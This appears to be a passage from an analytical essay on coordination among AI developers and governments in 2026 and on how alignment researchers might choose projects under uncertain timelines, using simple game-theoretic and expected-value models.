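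The draft deals with the overhang by tracking new chips and banning research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. But sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which satellites can't detect, so enforcement would depend on sales records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. The drafters think the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but they admit that the political will doesn't exist yet. In terms of the game, they want to make the penalty and the chance of detection high enough that even players who badly want to race would be careful.

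Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes a much less demanding plan. Private companies would build AGI under government rules and sell shares to investors around the world, so people in many countries would gain from one company's success. He thinks this would be easier to achieve than a new international project because it relies on existing company law and stock markets.

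Shared ownership can change players' incentives without inspectors. Suppose a player gets 5 for racing against a careful rival and 4 if both are careful. If each owns 20% of the other, the racer keeps only 80% of its 5, which is 4, so it gains nothing by racing against a careful rival. If each owns 25%, the racer keeps 3.75, and care becomes the better choice for a player that is more than 75% sure its rival will be careful. At 40%, care is never the worse choice.

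Owning shares in each other's companies lets rivals share profits, but it can't give a state the military power it wants. The government where a company is based could also seize foreigners' shares or take over the company. Wider ownership wouldn't necessarily slow anyone down either, because new shareholders may want faster growth. Ownership may widen without a plan, since Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a possible stock market listing, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A listing would let more people buy shares in one company, but it would not give the United States and China large stakes in each other's success.

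### What companies did in 2026

Companies and governments took several steps towards coordination in 2026 and one step back. None created an enforceable limit on AI development.

| Step | When | Who took it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the promise to pause | February | Anthropic alone | No, the promise had been voluntary |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | July | Employees of several companies jointly | No |
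| Pauses and delays in training | Second half of the year | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | No |
| Embedded evaluators | From September | Anthropic alone, then OpenAI | No |
| White House accord | September | Six companies and the president jointly | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in May and September | Both governments jointly | No enforceable duties announced |

Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise shows how hard it is for one company alone to keep a promise that requires sacrifice. Anthropic is now more like a company that will be careful only if others are, which gives its rivals less reason to expect restraint.

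In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. They asked it to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* emphasises that this is a request for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment.

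John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the letter would help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. In the game, such common knowledge raises each player's estimate of *p*. But signing a letter is easy, and the signatories didn't agree on what should follow. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, and signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. The letter shows wide support for having a way to slow down, but it is much weaker evidence that the companies would use it.

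Amodei's essay followed in September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

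Altman agreed with the call to pace development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. That would not slow the race inside the companies. So the leading rivals quickly matched the part of the proposal that lets others see whether they are holding back, but they didn't agree on how much to hold back.

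The governments reacted less favourably. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep American dominance. Its accusation has some basis, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

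OpenAI's halt to training its most capable models and Anthropic's six-week delay show that a leading developer can stop for a while without waiting for a treaty. They are stronger evidence than any statement because both companies lost time. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again, so neither could count on the other's restraint. The stops were also short, which fits the earlier point that a developer can pause without falling behind only if the pause is shorter than its lead.

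The White House accord brought in more companies. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These could provide some of the checking an agreement needs, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. It shows that competitors will accept similar oversight when the president asks them to.

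By November, Amodei was calling for laws on AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and wider rules on pace. He says Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. But he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so Amodei, the industry's leading advocate of pacing, is not asking for anything like MIRI's treaty.

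He also defends Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and market pressure makes others copy them. He admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is encouraging others to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices, and that those practices are still badly inadequate. The spread of embedded evaluators is good evidence that companies copy each other's precautions, but it is less clear that they would copy one that made them lose their lead.

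### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to start talks between their governments on AI, as The Standard reports in *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. When they met in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House announcement didn't specify when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover, or what each side would have to tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

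Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. One likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. In the same report, Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most the US-China relationship could support. He said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

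On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. This comparison is probably the part of the dialogue most useful for alignment research, since both countries can gain from better tests without slowing down. It resembles the topics that researchers from both countries had already agreed on in Singapore.

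The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, while the Chinese state agency Xinhua described the agreement more broadly as keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump still opposed global rules that might constrain AI. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

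So the two governments can cooperate on accidents that neither wants. A warning about a runaway agent might also stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But neither government has agreed to slow its companies or admit inspectors, and each will decide for itself what to report. The channel might raise trust a little, but it doesn't make cheating easier to detect.

Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes Chinese threats of countermeasures. The restrictions may protect the American lead, but they also change China's incentives. If mutual care would leave China permanently in second place, it might be worth only 2.5 to China instead of 4. China would then do better by racing whatever the United States does, even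 if racing against a careful rival is worth only 3. The restrictions also weaken a possible penalty for cheating, because a country that has already lost access to the best chips has less to fear from being cut off.

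## How should researchers choose work without an agreed plan?

A researcher or funder deciding what to do next year can't count on a global plan to guide them. They also don't know how much time is left, and the best project may depend on that.

### A quick project and a slow one

Suppose a researcher has two options. The quick project improves a monitor for models that a company already uses. It is worth 2 if time is short, but only 1 if time is long, because better monitors will probably replace it. The slow project starts a new line of theory. It is worth nothing if time is short and 4 if time is long. If *p* is the chance that time is short, the average values are

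quick: 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

slow: 4(1 − p) = 4 − 4p.

If the chance that time is short is 30%, the slow project has the higher expected value, 2.8 to 1.3. The two projects are equal at 60%. So a researcher who thinks time is probably short can still be right to choose the slow project, as long as they put the chance below 60%.

"Short" here means too short for the slow project to produce results, so *p* depends on the project as well as on the forecast. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord works through a real case, whether to write another book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that the chance of transformative AI within five years is one in five, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. Ord used to think there was no time for another book, but now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

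His conclusion depends on fairly long AI timelines. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said his median for transformative AI is 2038, although he can't rule out its arrival within nine months. If a project has a probability *p* of finishing too late to have any value, it has to be 1/(1 − *p*) times as valuable when it finishes in time to be as worthwhile as one that pays off equally well either way. That is 1.25 times at Ord's one in five and 2.5 times at 60%. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecasts should be much warier of starting a book.

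Unfinished work may still have some value, though. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand incomplete research agendas to the first capable AI researchers, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. If unfinished theory were worth 1 instead of 0 in the short case, the break-even point in the example would rise from 60% to 75%. This argument applies only to research that people can write down and pass on, and only if they can trust the AI that takes it over. An unfinished network of contacts in a foreign government would be much harder to hand over.

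### Does one person matter more when time is short?

People who recommend working on short timelines often argue that this work is neglected. If transformative AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on its safety, so each person's work matters more. If it comes later, governments and large companies may have joined in, and one person's work will make less difference.

*How much to optimize for the short timelines scenario*, a question and answer from 2022, points out that this argument depends on diminishing returns. If the hundredth researcher on a problem contributed as much as the first, crowding would not matter. The answer assumes that benefits grow with the logarithm of the field's size, so one more person in a field of size *x* adds about 1/*x*. It then gives a 50% chance that the field will be 10,000 times larger by the time AGI arrives and a 50% chance that it will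 have hardly grown. An extra person would add almost nothing in the first case and as much as they would today in the second, so on average they would still add about half as much as today.

Someone who used the average future size instead, about 5,000 times today's, would have discounted it by more than 99.9%. In the two-project example, halving the value of all work in the long case lowers the break-even point from 60% to about 43%. At a 30% chance that time is short, the slow project still has the higher expected value, 1.4 compared with 0.95.

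In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney gives more reasons to favour short timelines. People can predict the near future better, so their work is more likely to fit it. If AGI takes longer to arrive, they can change direction, whereas someone who prepared for 2040 may have nothing ready if it arrives in 2028. But movement building and some international agreements are largely serial work, which nobody can rush at the end. Delaney thinks the reasons for short timelines are slightly stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks AGI is 30% likely to have arrived.

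The choice also depends on how dangerous a researcher thinks AI is. Suppose a piece of work doubles humanity's odds of survival, whatever they were before.

| Chance of survival before | Chance after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 points |

The same work raises the chance of a good outcome most when that chance is near 50%. Someone who gives humanity a 50% chance if AI comes soon and 95% if it comes late should therefore focus on work that would help if it comes soon. A pessimist who puts those chances at 5% and 50% should focus on work that would help if it comes late. Delaney describes both arguments. Two researchers who agree on when AI is likely to arrive can thus have good reasons to choose opposite work. The calculation assumes that one person's work multiplies the odds equally in both cases, which nobody has measured.

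### Forethought's estimates

In their January 2026 analysis for Forethought, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill think that people who argue from neglect overlook how good the future would be without an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth more if that future would be good, and how good it would be may depend on when AI arrives.

They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, an American company that already leads the field will very likely have done it, progress will be very fast, and the world will look much as it does now. By 2035, China might be ahead, and governments will have had years to get used to capable AI. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation will probably be slower, which leaves more time to respond.

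For each date, Taylor and MacAskill separately estimated four probabilities, assuming no AI takeover. They estimated the chance that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling almost everything, and the chance that the world avoids disasters such as engineered pandemics. They also estimated the chance that power goes to people with good enough values, and the chance that those people bargain with others and don't settle on bad ideas too early. Multiplying the four gives a rough score for the future, where 1 is close to the best possible.

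| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor is far more hopeful than MacAskill, but both give the highest score to 2035. The main problem in 2027 is that a small group might seize power during very rapid progress, while in 2045 it is that authoritarian governments are more likely to lead. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which narrows the gap with 2035 but doesn't change the order.

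Their scores for 2035 are roughly 30% and 50% higher than for 2027. So a researcher who could cut the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do better to work on the 2027 case only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced people who can start immediately meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. With more time, they could build organisations and perhaps pay for many AI researchers that humans can control. For work such as preventing coups, which aims to improve the future rather than prevent an AI takeover, the analysis tentatively favours focusing on timelines of more than ten years.

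The scores deserve little weight. Taylor and MacAskill say they could easily have put the short case first if they had made their estimates on another day. The 30–50% difference is also small beside the possible effect of crowding. They cite past growth of 10–25% a year in the effective altruism community, and at those rates resources would multiply by two to six from 2027 to 2035. If returns are logarithmic, the value of one person's yearly contribution would fall by the same factor. But that person would have eight more years to contribute, and would be more senior for most of them. The analysis shows that the argument from neglect is incomplete, but it doesn't settle which date a given researcher should prepare for.

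### Would a better forecast help?

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause, argued in 2025 that more precise timelines would not change what people should do. She says people have known for years that the risk is too high and too close, so they should work on solutions. She thinks a good project works across a wide range of timelines, and that anyone who changes course with each new model has probably chosen a fragile strategy. Her example of a robust choice is campaigning for a pause.

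One commenter agreed that people plan too much around a single median year but denied that they already know what to do. The commenter thought that careful forecasts had persuaded governments and other outsiders to take the danger seriously. Elmore replied that forecasts make people panic and encourage them to quibble about dates instead of facing the evidence.

The two-project example supports part of her case. If a new forecast raises the chance that time is short from 30% to 40%, the researcher should still choose the slow project, so the time spent studying the forecast was wasted. At 30%, even a perfect forecast would raise the average result only from 2.8 to 3.4. But at 60%, where the two projects are equally good, it would raise the average from 1.6 to 2.8. Timelines are worth studying for people near their break-even point, and perhaps for those who advise many others.

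Elmore's own project also depends on time more than she suggests. A campaign can start at once, but judging by the nuclear precedent, negotiating an international pause could take years. If time is very short, campaigners may have to aim for something less than a treaty.

### When others' choices are known

The example has so far treated the researcher as if nobody else were working. Now suppose that each extra person on the same kind of project adds half as much as the one before. With nobody yet on quick projects, and a 30% chance of short time, the choice looks like this:

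| Others already on slow projects | Value of a slow project | Value of a quick project | Chance of short time at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 1.3 | 60% |
| One | 1.4 | 1.3 | 33% |
| Two | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0% |

If two people have already taken slow projects, the next person should take a quick one if there is any chance that time is short. If two people are already on quick projects and nobody is on a slow one, the slow project is better unless the chance that time is short exceeds 88%.

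Four researchers who can't see one another's choices might all do the same calculation and choose slow projects. Their combined work would be worth 5.25 on average, and nothing if time is short. If they choose in turn and can see what the others picked, three take slow projects and one takes a quick one. The average rises to 6.2, and the field still gets some useful work if time is short. As with the twenty teams earlier, the researchers only need to know what the others are doing.

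Researchers mostly don't know how effort is currently divided between short and long timelines. Ord suspects that people who work on AI safety already focus too much on short timelines, while governments and the rest of the world don't prepare enough for them. He isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of the work. Delaney would like someone to measure how much effort goes towards each timeline. A survey would take much less work than a global plan, and funders could use the results straight away.

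People can also divide the work by job and experience. Delaney suggests that staff at AI companies and in key government jobs should focus on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all believe the same forecast. This needs no survey, because each person already knows their own job and experience. Funders can also split their money between quick and slow projects, while a researcher usually has to choose one.

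### Assuming the shore is within reach

A swimmer who may be too far from land to survive can swim as if the shore were close enough. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish recommends a similar approach to people who expect AI to go badly. Ladish thinks they should look for developments that would make success possible and prepare for them, just as a good card player who is far behind plans for drawing an "out", a card that would let them win.

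Ignoring a case is harmless if every choice leads to the same result in it. In the earlier example with an uncertain storm, the swimmer drowns at either speed if the shore is far and the storm comes early, so that case can't affect the choice of speed. But the swimmer still has to consider a far shore with a late storm, where only the slower speed succeeds. The hopeless case matters again when the swimmer decides something else, such as whether to shout for a boat.

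Ignoring one such case doesn't justify ignoring several. Suppose an ambitious research programme is worth 10 if four assumptions are all true, while a modest one is worth 2 if a single assumption is true. If each assumption has an independent 50% chance, the ambitious programme is worth 0.625 on average and the modest one 1. A researcher used to saying "if that's false, we're doomed anyway" will compare 10 with 2 and choose wrongly. Yudkowsky allowed that there might be an argument for betting everything on an unlikely assumption, but said that a person could do it only once, and that in practice people do it repeatedly without keeping count.

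Ladish agrees that nobody should bet on a convenient scheme, and says that following his advice may mean spending most of one's time searching for outs. But he thinks it is reasonable to work on one necessary part of a solution while doubting that others will complete the rest. Commenters replied that card players know which cards are in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways the AI transition could go well, so someone who acts on the only way they can think of may ruin others they missed. Another commenter imagined 100 people following the advice without shared leadership and expected them to work at cross-purposes. Both objections are strongest for drastic actions such as a reckless political campaign, which could harm other people's plans much more than an unsuccessful interpretability project would.

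### Nine confident predictions

Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, saw people make convenient assumptions in an exercise he describes in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024). The exercise used *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game that players normally solve by moving things around to see what happens. Arnold instead asked people to write a complete plan before their first move, give each step a probability, and try to solve the level on the first attempt. Where they didn't know how part of the level worked, he recommended making two or three guesses.

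He first tried this with three young alignment researchers, one at a time. Each studied a level and decided that it was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. Each then gave that assumption about a 70% chance, although they said they would not normally have thought it likely. The plans based on these assumptions failed. Twice more, the researchers found new assumptions, gave them about 70%, and failed, though one researcher lowered a later estimate to 60%. If the stated probabilities had been right and the attempts independent, the chance of all nine predictions being wrong, as they were, would have been less than one in 30,000.

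A later group, with more experienced people and several pessimists, did better. One person's first plan worked. Another person failed but had estimated a suitably low chance of success. A third made three attempts, giving each about a 50% chance of success, and was shaken by how unexpected the mistakes were, even after expecting surprises.

These were informal sessions with a handful of people, so they can't show how common the mistake is among researchers. Arnold also notes that puzzle designers make levels counterintuitive on purpose, while real problems may not be. But a puzzle always has a solution, and players know when they have found it. Alignment researchers have neither advantage, and may never get nine clear failures to learn from.

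Arnold has no proven remedy. He has more hope for researchers who list their basic assumptions, ask what they would do if these were false, and learn from mentors who disagree with each other. He also recommends working backwards from the final goal. When practicing on puzzles, he often spent a long time on the parts that were easiest to move and felt he was making progress, then found that those parts had nothing to do with the solution.

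In *Alignment is not all you need* (2025), Dmitry Vaintrob argues that if people are so bad at solving complicated problems in one attempt, they should try to avoid situations that require it. He would give up on cases where researchers learn nothing new before the decisive step. He thinks a complete plan written now would tie people to today's limited understanding, and that researchers can do useful work before they can fully explain how it will save the world.

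Arnold replied that real plans won't cover everything, but that researchers should still be able to explain how their work fits into something that solves the hard parts. The two largely agreed by the end. Vaintrob's advice also conveniently sets aside the cases where alignment has to work the first time without new insights. That is reasonable if nothing anyone does now would help in those cases. MIRI's researchers would disagree, because they think those cases are likely and that governments can still avoid them by halting development.

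### How hard should one person work?

Working as hard as possible can reduce how much a researcher gets done, even for someone who thinks there may be only a year left. In the toy model of swimming, haste helped only when the deadline was close, and the same is true of working to exhaustion. Suppose one researcher steadily produces 1 unit of work a month. Another sprints, producing 1.3 units a month for six months, then burns out and produces only 0.5 units a month. The sprinter is ahead at first, but the steady researcher catches up after about 9.6 months. The numbers are invented, but any sprint that ends in exhaustion has a similar catch-up point.

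Ord writes that nobody knows whether the race against AI is "a sprint or a marathon", but there is still reason to favor a marathon pace. Some researchers believed in 2020 that a month of safety work just before AGI would be worth five ordinary months. If they were right, anyone working at half strength during that period would lose the equivalent of two and a half ordinary months of work each month.

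There is little evidence on overwork in research. *Overwhelmed and Unnoticed*, a review of burnout among biomedical scientists, began as a systematic review but couldn't be completed as one because there were too few studies of actual scientists. The most useful figures come from *The Effects of Research Activities on Biomedical Students' Mental Health*, which surveyed 1,079 students. About 13% of those who did less than an hour of research a day had published at least one paper, compared with 37% of those who did seven hours and 49% of those who did 14 or more. The share who had published was therefore about 24 percentage points higher at seven hours than at less than one, but only another 12 points higher at 14 or more.

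Even so, the students who worked longest were the most likely to have published. The survey therefore suggests that long hours bring diminishing returns, but not that they reduce output. It can't establish cause, since being close to publishing may lead students to work longer. Counting students with at least one paper also doesn't distinguish those with one from those with five.

*Ten simple rules to improve academic work–life balance* cites studies that found that output stops rising in proportion to hours worked past some threshold, and that tired people make more mistakes. It says long hours are acceptable before a deadline but not as a permanent habit. *The job performance and job burnout relationship*, a three-year study of academics, found that those who performed better reported less burnout. Burnout might harm performance, or doing badly at work might be exhausting. The study's statistical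 model explained only about 4% of the variation in burnout.

The risk of mistakes is probably a stronger reason to work at a steady pace in alignment than in most fields, because a tired researcher who overlooks a flaw in a safety test may persuade a company to release a dangerous model. Still, a short sprint can make sense before a real deadline, such as when a tester has two weeks until a release. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he had deliberately overworked when he thought humanity's chances were near even, had burned himself out to some degree, and didn't regret it. His reasoning fits the table of odds above, where effort helps most when the outcome is close. It is harder to apply in advance, because a researcher who doesn't know when the critical months will come can't tell when to overwork.
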